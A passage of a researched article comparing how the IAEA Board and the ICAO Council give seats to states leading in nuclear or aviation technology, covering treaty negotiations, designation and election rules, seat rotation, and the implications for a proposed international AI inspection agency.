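# Reserved seats for technologically leading states: the IAEA Board, the ICAO Council and proposed AI bodies

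## Two international councils that make room for leading states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) both have the two-level structure common among large international bodies. Every member state has one vote in a plenary body, and a much smaller limited body governs between the plenary body's sessions. The IAEA's founding treaty reserves seats on the limited body for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. ICAO's requires the voters to make room for the states that matter most in air transport. A technology seat is one that a state holds because it leads in the relevant technology or industry.

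### What the two organisations do

The IAEA, based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear science and applies safeguards, the inspections and other checks that verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An earlier attempt at international control, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission of 1946, achieved almost nothing in six years of argument over what inspectors could see and measure. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a new agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and twelve states later drafted a treaty, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* by the non-proliferation researcher Noah Mayhew (2026), which draws on the agency's archives. An international conference approved the treaty, the IAEA's *Statute*, on 23 October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957. All member states belong to the General Conference, which meets every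 year and had 181 members in December 2025, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. The smaller Board of Governors has 35 members and meets five times a year. Under the Statute, the General Conference elects part of the Board, admits new member states, approves the budget or sends it back, and must consent to the Board's choice of Director General. The Board carries out the agency's functions, including safeguards.

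ICAO, in Montréal, is a United Nations agency with 193 member states. It sets common standards for international flight, including airworthiness, pilots' licences, air traffic control and accident investigation. These standards allow one country to accept an aircraft or a pilot that another has certified. ICAO dates its establishment to 1944, when a conference in Chicago produced its treaty, the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention). A provisional organisation did the work until the Convention came into force, and the first election to the permanent Council followed in 1947. The plenary body, the Assembly, must meet at least once every three years. It elects the Council, votes the budget and sets the general direction. The Council, whose membership is limited, adopts the international standards, appoints the Secretary General and reports breaches of the Convention.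 According to ICAO, Council members may also have to arbitrate between states. The Council had 36 seats until an amendment raised the number to 40 on 12 June 2026. The Assembly filled the four new seats on 20 November by electing Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia, as allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026) reported.

ICAO's Assembly has more control over its Council than the IAEA's General Conference has over its Board. The ICAO Council is "responsible to the Assembly" and must carry out its directions, according to the text of the Convention on the legal database PacLII. The Assembly may also take up any matter that the treaty has not specifically assigned to the Council, and it can take back powers that it has delegated. The IAEA's General Conference may discuss anything within the scope of the Statute, but outside a fixed list of powers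 it can mostly only make recommendations, unless the Board refers a question to it for decision. Many of the states that negotiated the Statute in 1956 had wanted the General Conference to rank above the Board, Mayhew reports. They did not get this, at least on paper, which made the composition of the Board more important.

### Why a smaller body, and who sits on it

Time and money are the practical objections to having every member of an organisation with more than 150 states govern all the time. If each of ICAO's 193 delegations spoke for five minutes on a single item, the item would take sixteen hours. With forty delegations, it takes three hours and twenty minutes. The Council sits for most of the year, according to ICAO's *Supporting Documentation for the Election of Four Additional Member States* (2026), and its members' delegations also staff standing committees on finance, aviation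 security, the environment and other subjects. Every Council state keeps a permanent delegation in Montréal and pays for its representative. Since 1950 the Assembly has treated a state's candidacy as a sign that it intends to do so. Many small states would find that a high cost for a say in bodies such as the committee on joint support of air navigation services.

Most member states have no seat at any one time. The IAEA Board seats 35 of the agency's 181 members and the ICAO Council seats 40 of 193, about one in five in each case.

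This is hard to reconcile with sovereign equality, the principle that all states have equal legal standing whatever their size, wealth or power. Article IV of the IAEA Statute bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its members", and the Chicago Convention applies the same idea by giving each state one vote in the Assembly. The principle is easy to honour in a plenary body, where Malta and the United States each have one vote. It is harder to honour in a limited body, because someone must decide which states sit and by what test.

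Leading states would be unlikely to accept a council filled by strict rotation or by lottery, though either method would treat all states alike. With 193 members, 40 seats and three-year terms, each state would sit on the ICAO Council about once every fourteen and a half years. The country with the largest airlines would spend more than eleven of those years off the council while others wrote the standards for its aircraft and crews. It might well stop taking the standards seriously, or leave the organization. Free election has a different weakness for leading states, because a majority of small states could fill the council with small states.

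States argued over reserved seats on the IAEA Board before the agency existed. An early American draft of the Statute proposed a Board of sixteen, with ten seats for the states that contributed the most technical help or nuclear material, or that produced the most material. Belgium, then one of the main producers of source materials (uranium and thorium in the forms from which nuclear fuel is made), argued that producers had a right to seats as the states "without whom there would be no Agency". Denmark, responding to the same draft, feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". India's delegate went much further, warning that a Board controlled by a few industrial countries would produce a colonial situation in the atomic age. All three statements are in Mayhew's account of the 1955–56 talks.

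The Belgian and Danish positions were largely compatible, since Belgium was talking about what the agency needed to work and Denmark about rank. A guaranteed seat can place a state above the others even if the organisation cannot do without that state. Most participants in the working group accepted that some seats should go to the most important contributors without an election, and a few openly called these seats permanent. The sharper objections concerned a further set of places for producers of nuclear material, and the overall balance between seats that the Board itself would fill and seats that the General Conference would fill. In Mayhew's account of the talks, nobody insisted on choosing members without regard to nuclear capability.

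The IAEA Statute proclaims sovereign equality in one article and favours advanced states in another. The usual legal justification is that states are equal in that none is bound without its consent, and each IAEA member agreed to the whole Statute, including the article on the Board. This is legally sound, but it is a weak answer to a state that joined decades later and had to accept the text as it stood.

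### Four ways of giving leading states more say

A treaty can favour leading states by giving them seats on a decision-making body or by giving them more power over its decisions. States can hold seats by reservation or by custom, and weighted votes or vetoes can give them more power over the outcome. International organisations combine these devices in different ways, and people who speak loosely of "permanent members" often confuse them.

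A reserved seat is one that a treaty sets aside, so the wider membership cannot vote to give it to another state. The treaty may name the holder or only describe the kind of state that qualifies. Article VI of the IAEA Statute takes the second approach. It reserves places for "the ten members most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes the production of source materials, and adds a place for the most advanced member in any region of the world not represented among the ten. Each year the outgoing Board decides which states qualify for these designated seats, currently thirteen of the 35. The General Conference elects only the other 22 members. Because the Statute describes the holders instead of naming them, a rising nuclear state can in theory displace a declining one without any change to the treaty.

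A seat held by custom has no such protection. The state must stand for election like any other candidate, but voters return it so regularly that rivals stop standing against it. The technology seats at ICAO are largely of this kind, although the custom has some basis in the treaty. Article 50(b) of the Chicago Convention requires the Assembly to give "adequate representation" to "the States of chief importance in air transport", to the states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and to states from regions that would otherwise be unrepresented on the Council. The article obliges the Assembly to do this when it votes, but it gives no state a right to a seat and doesn't specify the number of places or how to measure importance.

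ICAO's tables of past elections show how the voters carried out that duty. From 1977 to 2001 the Assembly held nine regular elections, each with ten places for states of chief importance in air transport. The same ten states were the only candidates every time: Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union (later Russia), the United Kingdom and the United States. The outcome was hard to tell apart from reserved seats, but legally it was weaker because it depended on the voters keeping to the custom. Even an unopposed candidate needs a majority of the votes cast in a secret ballot, and in both 2022 and 2025 the ballot for this group of states left one place empty.

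Each member of the IAEA Board has one vote, and the ICAO Council decides by a majority of its members, so the United States' vote on the Council counts the same as Ethiopia's or Oman's. By contrast, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, uses weighted voting, in which members have unequal numbers of votes. An IMF member's votes rise with its quota, the capital subscription that broadly reflects its weight in the world economy.

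The UN Charter gives five named states permanent seats on the Security Council, the strictest form of reserved seat, and lets any one of them veto a substantive resolution that all other members support. Neither the IAEA Board nor the ICAO Council has a comparable arrangement. Some IAEA Board decisions, such as those on the budget, require a two-thirds majority, which makes it easier for a group of states to block them, but no state can do so alone.

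The two councils therefore give leading states one of the more modest privileges in the range. Leading states get a seat, by right at the IAEA and through a mixture of treaty duty and habit at ICAO, but their votes count the same as any other member's. This probably helps explain why organisations founded on sovereign equality accepted the arrangement, since a small state that wins election has the same vote as the largest nuclear or aviation power. It also means that neither formula alone gives a leading state control over decisions.

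### Why the question arises for artificial intelligence

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" have made the nuclear agency a familiar model in debates about artificial intelligence. These calls are usually for international inspectors who could check what the developers of powerful AI systems are doing, much as the IAEA's inspectors check nuclear sites. They tend to leave open who would govern the inspectors.

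The IAEA Board appoints the Director General, subject to the General Conference's approval, and the Director General runs the staff under the Board's authority and control. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would need a body of limited membership with similar powers, and its founders would have to decide, as the IAEA's negotiators did in 1956, whether to guarantee seats to leading states. Only a small number of countries are frontier AI states, meaning states that host the developers of the most capable models or the computing power needed to train them. An agency that those states declined to join would have little to inspect. But if they all had guaranteed seats, the governments with the most to lose from a strict inspection would help supervise the people who carry it out. The founders would also have to decide whether the council itself judges which states belong in the group, as at the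 IAEA, or the whole membership does so by secret ballot, as at ICAO.

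## How the IAEA Board designates the most advanced states

The IAEA's founders let the outgoing Board decide which states are the most advanced. The General Conference learns the result but does not vote on it. The first American plan was much simpler, and the rule grew more complicated as more states joined the talks.

### The bargain of 1955 and 1956

According to *Atoms for Peace*, by two advisers to the American negotiators (Bechhoefer and Stein 1957), the United States at first tied seats to contributions. Its outline of March 1954 put the main contributors on the Board and suggested that they might also have special voting rights, for example on how the agency allocated nuclear material. The United States then wrote a full draft with Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Portugal, South Africa and the United Kingdom. That draft, of August 1955, proposed a Board of sixteen with only six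 elected members. Of the other ten seats, five were for the most important contributors of technical help and fissionable material, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and five were for the main producers and contributors of source materials. The eight negotiators were among the few states that had fissionable material or large uranium resources, so they were in effect dividing ten seats among states like themselves.

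The negotiators also considered two simpler methods. The first was to weight each state's vote by its contributions, but they dropped this because contributions of different materials were so hard to value. The second was to give the leading atomic powers permanent seats, but they could not find criteria that would hold over the long term. This difficulty helps explain why the final text does not name the favoured states. The Soviet Union was still insisting in July 1955 that no state should have a privileged position in the agency. By October it was proposing that the permanent members of the UN Security Council should also be permanent members of the Board. The other negotiators did not pursue this proposal.

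The United States sent the August draft to 84 governments for comment, and about forty replied. Israel complained that no major international organisation used "so tortuous a method for the selection of its governing body". Burma feared a monopoly by a few countries. Egypt said that states claiming seats for superiority in atomic energy should have to prove that superiority. Mayhew sets these replies beside two arguments from within the negotiating group, Belgium's claim that uranium producers had a right to seats and India's warning of a "colonial situation". India's phrase had some basis, since Belgium's uranium came mostly from the Congo, then its colony.

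Egypt's objection has probably held up best. The Statute lists no indicators and sets no procedure by which a state must prove its claim, and governments have argued ever since about what should count.

From late February to mid-April 1956, the original eight states met in Washington with Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union. They considered proposals for a Board of 16 to 24 seats and settled on 23. According to Bechhoefer and Stein, the Board grew because the number of negotiators grew, and most of the extra seats were for "atomic have-nots". Debate in the UN General Assembly also encouraged this expansion. Elected seats rose from six of 16 to ten of 23, still less than half, although many states at the talks had wanted elected members to outnumber designated ones.

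India was the first to suggest dividing the world into eight regions, and the group adopted its list with two names changed. The final text guarantees a seat to the most advanced state in each region. India had protested most sharply about domination by industrial countries, but this rule gave it a very secure seat because South Asia was a region of its own and India was its obvious leader.

The Washington draft also dropped the 1955 draft's requirement that a state contribute to the agency to hold one of the ten unelected seats. A state now only had to be advanced or belong to one of the other favoured categories. When a larger conference met in New York that autumn to approve the Statute, Denmark and Iran proposed that the Board at least take contributions into account. The Danish delegate argued that advanced countries helping the others was the whole idea of the agency. South Africa asked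 who would decide which transactions counted as contributions and what they were worth. Denmark and Iran withdrew their amendment. A state can therefore hold a designated seat while giving the agency nothing beyond its ordinary dues. Contributions would have been difficult to measure, as South Africa argued, but "advancement" seems no easier to measure.

In New York, all twelve negotiators defended the formula as a package. The American delegate warned that changing even a small part would affect the whole. India's delegate, Homi Bhabha, disliked parts of the article but accepted it for much the same reason. The conference approved the article by 71 votes to 1, with three abstentions. Critics won concessions that the General Conference would consider a review of the Statute at its fifth annual session, and that states from Asia, Africa and Latin America would fill all six elected places on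 the Preparatory Commission, the temporary body that set up the agency.

In 1957 there was no outgoing Board to make the first designations, so the Commission made them. Its other twelve members were the twelve negotiating states. Of the thirteen seats it filled, eleven went to negotiating states, one to Japan, which also sat on the Commission, and one to Sweden, which did not. Belgium was the only negotiating state without a designated seat that year, but the Statute named it among the states that would take turns in a separate group of seats for uranium producers.

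### The procedure in Article VI.A.1

The current text, on the IAEA website, amounts to this sequence:

1. At least sixty days before the General Conference's annual session, the sitting Board picks the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials".
2. It checks which areas have no state among those ten. An area is one of the eight groups of states named in Article VI: North America, Latin America, the Far East, South East Asia and the Pacific, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and South Asia, and Africa.
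3. For each area left empty, it adds the most advanced member state in that area.
4. The General Conference fills the other 22 seats by election, half of them at each annual session, because elected states serve for two years.
5. The designated states take their seats when that session ends and serve until the end of the next one, about a year later.

The article does not stop the Board from designating the same state again the following year, but most elected members cannot be re-elected to the same kind of seat for the next term.

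The number of designated seats depends on how many of the eight areas the ten most advanced states cover. If they cover *k* areas, the Board must add 8 − *k* regional members, which makes 18 − *k* designated seats in all. The ten currently cover five areas, so there are thirteen designated seats, which together with the 22 elected members make a Board of 35. If the ten covered six areas, the Board would shrink to 34. Bechhoefer and Stein noted the same dependence in the first version of the rule, where the figure of 23 depended on the top five states continuing to come from three areas.

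Put another way, the designated members are the most advanced state in each of the eight areas, plus any other states in the world's top ten. The leader of an area therefore keeps its seat however far it falls in the world ranking, as long as no other state in that area overtakes it. The top ten cover five areas, so only five of the thirteen seats depend on the world ranking: those of the second state in North America, the second in the Far East, and the second, third and fourth in Western Europe.

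Although the rule refers to the "ten members most advanced", most of the states concerned compete for seats within their own regions. If Brazil entered the top ten and displaced the Netherlands, Brazil would gain nothing, because it already has a seat as the most advanced state in Latin America. The Netherlands would lose its seat, and the Board would shrink by one. If a third Far Eastern state instead displaced India from the top ten, India would keep a seat as the most advanced state in the Middle East and South Asia, and the Board would grow by one.

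The Board designates members by a simple majority of those present and voting, and states seeking another year can vote. If all 35 members vote, the thirteen designated members need five more votes to renew themselves as a group.

### The first Board and the producers' seats

The 1957 version of Article VI.A.1 began with the five most advanced states instead of ten. Its areas were also slightly different, with Africa and the Middle East forming one area and South Asia another. The Preparatory Commission chose Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States as the five most advanced. These states came from North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe, which left five areas unrepresented. The Commission then added Brazil for Latin America, South Africa for Africa and the Middle East, India for South Asia, Australia for South East Asia and the Pacific, and Japan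 for the Far East.

A second paragraph, since abolished, created three more designated seats. Two were for "other producers of source materials", meaning producers not already seated among the most advanced states. The article limited these two seats to Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal. The third seat was for a supplier of technical assistance. No state could hold the same kind of seat under this paragraph two years in a row.

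The four producers shared two seats and could not serve consecutive terms, so they had to alternate in pairs. Czechoslovakia and Portugal came first, in 1957, and Belgium and Poland had to follow. Each pair had one NATO member and one Soviet ally. The rotation returned Czechoslovakia and Portugal to the Board in 1963, according to Mayhew. The technical assistance seat went to Sweden in 1957 and to Norway in 1963. Both had considerable nuclear skills but lacked source materials of their own.

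At the 1956 conference, the Philippines proposed that the General Conference elect members to all three producers' seats. Its delegate asked what good a producer did the agency if it contributed nothing. The Philippines did not press for a vote, but the negotiators accepted that the promised review should reconsider these seats, because many more states were likely to become large producers of uranium or thorium within five years.

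The Statute's list of four uranium producers became outdated when the Congo became independent in 1960 and Belgium lost the colony's uranium. Belgium stayed on the list until 1 June 1973, when an amendment removing the whole paragraph came into force. A uranium industry can still help a state's case for being "most advanced", but it no longer earns a seat by itself. Niger complained in 1977 that it would be "absurd" if the regions with the principal uranium producers could not make themselves heard on the Board. Niger has a seat for 2025–27, as do Belgium and Portugal from the old list, but all three had to win election (IAEA, 2025).

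### The formula since 1973

The 1973 amendment also raised the number of "most advanced" states from five to nine, separated Africa from the Middle East, and grouped the Middle East with South Asia. An amendment adopted in 1984 raised the number of these states to ten to make room for China.

| Board of | Most advanced overall | Regional places | Producers and technical assistance | Elected | Total |
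|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| 1963 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 25 |
| 1973 | 9 | 3 | – | 22 | 34 |
| Since 1984 | 10 | 3 | – | 22 | 35 |

Until 1973 the designated members held a majority of the Board, at first by 13 seats to 10 and later by 13 to 12. The 1973 amendment left them with 12 of 34 seats, even though it also added four places for the most advanced states.

The twelve states designated in 1973 were Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, West Germany, India, Italy, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Board's papers separated the top nine from the three regional members only in 1957, so the regional members of 1973 have to be deduced. A regional member must be the only designated state from its area, and six of the twelve meet this condition: Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the Soviet Union. The Soviet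 Union plainly belonged among the top nine. Japan and India probably did too, since both had nuclear power stations running by then and the other three had none. That leaves Brazil as the regional member for Latin America, South Africa for Africa, and Australia for South East Asia and the Pacific. India's place in the top nine is the least certain, because South Africa mined a lot of uranium and might have ranked above it.

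For 2025–26 the Board designated thirteen states, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025): Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eight of these share an area with another designated member, so they must be among the top ten. Russia and, most likely, India complete the ten. The regional places then go to Australia, Brazil and South Africa, the same three as in 1973.

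### June designations and states that take turns

The Board makes its choice at its June meeting, well before the deadline. In 2025 its notice to the General Conference was dated 1 July, and the session opened on 15 September. The one-page notice lists the thirteen names but does not rank them, give reasons, or distinguish the ten from the three.

The Board met from 8 to 12 June 2026 and designated the members for 2026–27. In a statement to that meeting, the EU (2026) took note of the decision and objected that Russia remained a designated member while violating Ukraine's sovereignty. The General Conference held its election on 17 September. *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists eleven winners for 2026–28: Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia and Sweden.

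Brazil's election is surprising because it had been the designated member for Latin America until that week. A state with a designated seat doesn't need an elected one, so another Latin American state must have taken the designated seat for 2026–27. That state was almost certainly Argentina, which was in the second year of its elected term in 2025–26 and could not stand for immediate re-election. None of the other twelve states designated for 2025–26 won an elected seat in September, which is consistent with their having kept their designated seats.

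Argentina and Brazil appear to have been swapping designated and elected seats for decades. On the first Board, in 1957, Brazil held a designated seat and Argentina an elected one. They had switched by 1963 and switched back by 1973. Both were on the Board in each of those years, as they were in 2025–26. The ban on immediate re-election applies only to a state seeking the same category of seat again, so two states that trade categories every two years can both stay on the Board indefinitely. The June timetable helps, because the state giving up the designated seat knows this three months before the election and can stand as a candidate. The arrangement is hard to reconcile with Article VI.A.1, which calls for the most advanced state in Latin America, because the lead is very unlikely to alternate between Argentina and Brazil on a regular schedule.

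The evidence for rotation is thinner in Western Europe. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had designated seats in both 1973 and 2025. The area's fourth designated seat belonged to Italy in 1973 and to the Netherlands in 2025, when Italy was on the Board as an elected member. This could be rotation among the area's middle-ranking nuclear states, or it could reflect a change in their ranking, because Italy shut down its nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987. The fourth seat stayed in Western Europe even though South Korea had a far larger nuclear power industry than the Netherlands by 2025.

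### "De facto permanent members"

In 1969, during talks on enlarging the Board, the United States remarked that the designated seats already amounted to "11 de facto permanent members", although each state's term formally ended after a year. In 1957, before the agency opened, Bechhoefer and Stein had expected that only the top five atomic powers could claim de facto permanent membership, for as long as they kept their lead.

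The number eleven is a little odd, because Article VI.A.1 then produced ten seats, and the three seats for producers and technical assistance had to change hands every year. The most likely explanation is that the count includes both Argentina and Brazil, which took turns in the Latin American seat. Nine other states held designated seats under Article VI.A.1 in both 1957 and 1963: Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

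Later Boards confirm the remark. All ten states designated as most advanced in 1957, counting Russia as the Soviet Union's successor, were designated again for 2025–26, although South Africa was off the Board for part of the intervening period and Brazil sometimes sat as an elected member. The list has mainly grown over those 68 years, with Germany and China the clearest additions.

Several factors help keep the same states in the designated seats. A designated state may serve any number of consecutive years, and it votes on its own renewal. States outside an area cannot displace that area's leader. Nuclear industries also take decades to build, so even a strict ranking would change slowly. The lack of agreed indicators may matter just as much, because a state that thinks it has overtaken a sitting member has no agreed score to support its claim.

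Governments have disagreed about whether this is a fault. In the 1969 talks Italy said that, under the Statute's philosophy, the agency needed its most advanced members to take part "directly and continuously" in its work. India, which by then benefited from the system, welcomed that account. The point is reasonable, since the Board oversees inspections and has to understand what the inspectors find. Pakistan argued in the same talks that if there had to be permanent seats, only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them, but it found little support. In 1977 the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, objected that the ban on immediate re-election treated elected members worse than designated ones. From 2015 Iran complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership", which is a hostile but fair description of the procedure.

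The one-year term still has some effect because the Board must decide again every June. A majority can then leave a state out without amending the Statute, as it did with South Africa in 1977.

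## How the ICAO Assembly elects states of chief importance

All ICAO members vote by secret ballot on which states are of chief importance in air transport, under Article 50(b) of the Chicago Convention, whereas at the IAEA a majority of the 35-member Board decides which states are most advanced. For most of ICAO's history these ballots have been a formality for the leading air powers, but in the early decades they were real contests, and several important aviation countries lost.

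### What states asked for in 1944

Fifty-two states attended the Chicago conference, which opened in November 1944. The Soviet Union had turned down its invitation. According to ICAO, the committee that designed the new organisation started with four proposals, from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, and used Canada's draft as the basis for discussing the organisation's structure.

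Tourtellot (1981), in *Membership Criteria for the ICAO Council*, drew on the conference proceedings to describe the plans for Council seats, which differed widely. The United States wanted the treaty to name the leading states. It proposed a council of fifteen, with two seats each for itself, the Soviet Union and the British Commonwealth, and one each for Brazil, China and France. Of the other six seats, three would go to Europe, two to Latin America, and one to Africa and Asia together.

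Naming the privileged states was fairly normal during the Second World War. *Representation and Power in International Organization* (Cogan, 2009) gives two examples. A relief agency founded in 1943 had a central committee of China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and a shipping board set up in August 1944 also had four named members. Cogan knew of no organisation founded since the UN Charter of 1945 whose treaty gave named states a permanent privilege. An older precedent in aviation was the commission that drafted the first major air treaty in 1919, which had two seats each for France, Italy, Japan and the British Empire, and one each for seven smaller states. By 1929 the great powers had lost their extra votes in the permanent body that followed.

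Canada proposed a council of twelve, with eight seats for the most important air states and four for states that the Assembly would elect from other regions. The American plan would have given the leading states nine of fifteen seats, so they would have held a clear majority under either plan.

Britain and the United States disagreed mostly about the new organisation's powers rather than who would sit on its Council. Britain wanted an international authority that could regulate fares and the number of flights, while the United States wanted airlines to compete. The conference failed to agree on economic questions, as Tourtellot notes, and the organisation dealt mainly with technical ones. This probably made Council seats easier to allocate, since the Council would not be dividing up the world's air traffic.

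Smaller states worried that a separate class of important states would cause resentment. Cuba and Mexico wanted a simple election to a council of fifteen, with "adequate representation" for the most developed air states and for the different regions. Portugal suggested favouring the states "which have attained the largest development in civil aviation", a phrase that could have covered a small country whose aviation was growing quickly. Australia wanted separate recognition for the largest operators, the users of air transport, the pioneers of aviation, and the countries that contributed to aircraft design and engineering. It had a good claim as a pioneer and a large user, but a much weaker one as a manufacturer.

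The final text, Article 50(b), is closest in form to the Cuban and Mexican proposal. Like that proposal, it requires "adequate representation" without naming any state, and it sets no number of seats for any of its three categories. The conference's executive committee unanimously favoured giving eight of the Council's 21 seats to the leading air states, five to the main providers of air navigation facilities and eight to the regions. In 1947 the first Assembly changed this to eight, seven and six, which left the leading states' share at 38 per cent.

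The *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation*, which governed the provisional organisation until the Convention came into force, used the same formula. The conference elected the provisional council on 6 December 1944 but filled only 20 of its 21 seats. According to ICAO, it left one of the seats for leading air states open in case the Soviet Union joined. The delegates evidently had particular states in mind for these seats, although the agreement did not name the Soviet Union.

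### The three ballots

The Assembly elects the whole Council every three years, in three ballots, one for each category in Article 50(b). Part One is for states of chief importance in air transport, Part Two for the largest contributors of air navigation facilities, and Part Three for geographic representation.

Soon after the session opens, the Assembly sets the maximum number of seats to be filled in each part of the election. The outgoing Council recommends these numbers, and for the 2025 election it proposed eleven, twelve and thirteen, according to ICAO's *Supporting Documentation for the Election of Member States* (2024). Because the Convention sets only the total, the Assembly can change the split without amending the treaty.

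States have 48 hours from the opening of the session to enter Part One or Part Two. The election rules on ICAO's website contain no entry test. A candidate for Part One doesn't need a minimum number of aircraft or passengers, and no committee checks whether it is plausibly a state of chief importance. In 1956, for example, the Philippines and Venezuela stood in Part One.

The Part One vote takes place within four days of the Assembly's opening. Each member state casts one secret ballot and can vote for up to as many candidates as there are places. A candidate needs votes from more than half of the states that submit a ballot. If more candidates reach a majority than there are places, those with the most votes win. If fewer do, the Assembly votes again on the remaining candidates. If no candidate reaches a majority in a round, the Assembly shortens the list to about twice the number of unfilled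 places.

A state that loses in Part One becomes a candidate in Part Two, which follows immediately, unless it has asked not to be considered. After Part Two, states without a seat have about 48 hours to enter Part Three. A leading air state can therefore have three chances to win a seat, and seats won in any part carry the same vote and term.

Even when there are only as many candidates as seats, each candidate needs votes from a majority of the states voting. A state cannot vote against a candidate, but leaving a name unmarked has the same effect, because the ballot still counts toward the total used to calculate the majority. Tourtellot gives figures for two elections in which ten states stood for ten places in Part One. In 1977, 119 states voted, so a candidate needed 60 votes. Canada received 110 and Australia 93. In 1980, 127 states voted and the threshold was 64. France came first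 with 122 votes. The United States, which had the world's largest aviation industry, came last with 107 because twenty states did not vote for it, but it still received 43 more votes than it needed.

The voting method also lets a coordinated majority fill all eleven Part One places. If all 193 member states voted, 97 of them could do this by voting for the same eleven candidates, because no other candidate could get more than 96 votes. The eleven states that held Part One seats in 2019 have eleven votes, 86 short of a majority, whereas the designated members of the IAEA Board are only five votes short of a majority on the Board.

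The IAEA Statute requires the Board to designate ten states, so a state that is plainly among the ten most advanced can cite the text if the Board leaves it out. A state left off the ICAO Council can't make the same argument from Article 50(b), which requires the Assembly to give adequate representation to a category of states. A Council with ten of the eleven biggest air powers would arguably meet that requirement, and the member states decide by voting who belongs in the category. Tourtellot thought the IAEA's equivalent rule "relatively unambiguous" by comparison. That is generous because the Statute contains no indicators of advancement, although it does fix the number of places.

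### Part One from 1947 to 2019

The first Assembly met in Montréal in May 1947, and eleven states stood for the eight places in Part One. The winners were the United States, Canada, Mexico and Brazil from the Americas, and the United Kingdom, France, Belgium and the Netherlands from Europe. China, Australia and Argentina lost but then won seats in Part Two.

At the next two elections the Assembly did not use the three parts, because there were no more candidates than seats. In 1950 twenty states stood for the 21 seats, and the Assembly suspended the rule and elected all of them in a single secret ballot. Spain filled the empty seat in June 1951. In 1953, when the Assembly met in Brighton, there were exactly 21 candidates, and it did the same again. Nineteen of them were already on the Council; Norway replaced Denmark and Lebanon replaced Iraq. Between 1950 and 1956, therefore, no Council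 member held its seat specifically as a state of chief importance.

Part One was contested again in 1956, when fifteen states stood for its eight places. The table, compiled from ICAO's election records, shows how competition then gradually disappeared.

| Election | Places in Part One | Candidates | Defeated in Part One | New among the winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 8 | 11 | Argentina, Australia, China | (first election) |
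| 1950, 1953 | – | – | Single ballot for the whole Council | – |
| 1956 | 8 | 15 | Belgium, India, Italy, Mexico, Philippines, Spain, Venezuela | Australia, Sweden |
| 1959 | 8 | 13 | Belgium, Colombia, West Germany, Italy, Mexico | Denmark |
| 1962 | 9 | 9 | None | Italy, Norway |
| 1965 | 9 | 9 | None | West Germany, Sweden |
| 1968 | 9 | 9 | None | Japan |
| 1971 | 9 | 10 | Australia | Soviet Union |
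| 1973 (extra seat) | 1 | 1 | None | Netherlands |
| 1974 | 10 | 11 | Netherlands | Australia |
| 1977–2001 (nine elections) | 10 | 10 each time | None | None |
| 2004–2019 (six elections) | 11 | 11 each time | None | China, from 2004 |

In the fifteen regular elections the Assembly held from 1977 to 2019, every Part One candidate won. Brazil, Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States won Part One seats in every three-part ballot from 1947 to 2019.

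The other three winners of 1947 dropped out of Part One. Two of them, Belgium and Mexico, lost there in both 1956 and 1959 and never stood there again. Both won seats in Part Two in 1956, but in 1959 they lost there too and had to stand in Part Three. Mexico probably lost in Part Three as well, because it is missing from ICAO's list of states that sat on the Council continuously from 1947 to 2019, and 1959 is the only election in which it appears to have failed to win a seat. From 1962 Mexico stood in Part Two and won regularly.

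The Netherlands lasted longer, winning in Part One in 1956, 1959 and 1962. It moved to Part Two for the elections of 1965 and 1968, and lost there in 1971. When the Council gained three seats in 1973, the Netherlands was the only candidate for the extra place in Part One. It held this seat for about a year and a half. In 1974 Australia regained its place in Part One, and the Netherlands apparently lost in Part Two as well.

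Argentina never won in Part One, and after its defeat in 1947 it stood in Part Two at every three-part election. ICAO still lists it as a continuous member of the Council, along with Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India (which also never won in Part One), the United Kingdom and the United States.

Scandinavia also left Part One in the 1960s. Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which jointly ran the airline SAS, took turns on the Council. Sweden won a Part One place in 1956, Denmark in 1959, Norway in 1962 and Sweden again in 1965. In 1968 Denmark stood in Part Two instead, and Japan took the ninth place in Part One. Like the Netherlands, the Scandinavian countries had a large airline for their size, but they were now competing with Italy, West Germany and Japan, whose economies were much bigger. Those three had been enemy states in 1944 and were not at the Chicago conference.

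The Soviet Union joined ICAO in 1970 and won a seat in Part One at its first opportunity, in 1971, nearly 27 years after the Chicago conference had left a place open for it. Ten candidates stood for the nine Part One seats. Australia lost, but it won a seat in Part Two at the same Assembly.

### Seats held by custom

By 1977 states no longer competed for the Part One seats, although no rule change had caused this. Tourtellot wrote that the seats in the first two parts had been "tacitly conceded" to the main air states. He found Australia's place especially hard to explain by size alone, because it built few aircraft and its international airline carried fewer passengers than most western European airlines. Australia was unusually dependent on flying because of its distance from other countries, and it had helped to found the organisation. Tourtellot was surprised that the many newly independent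 states in the Assembly had not replaced it with a country such as China.

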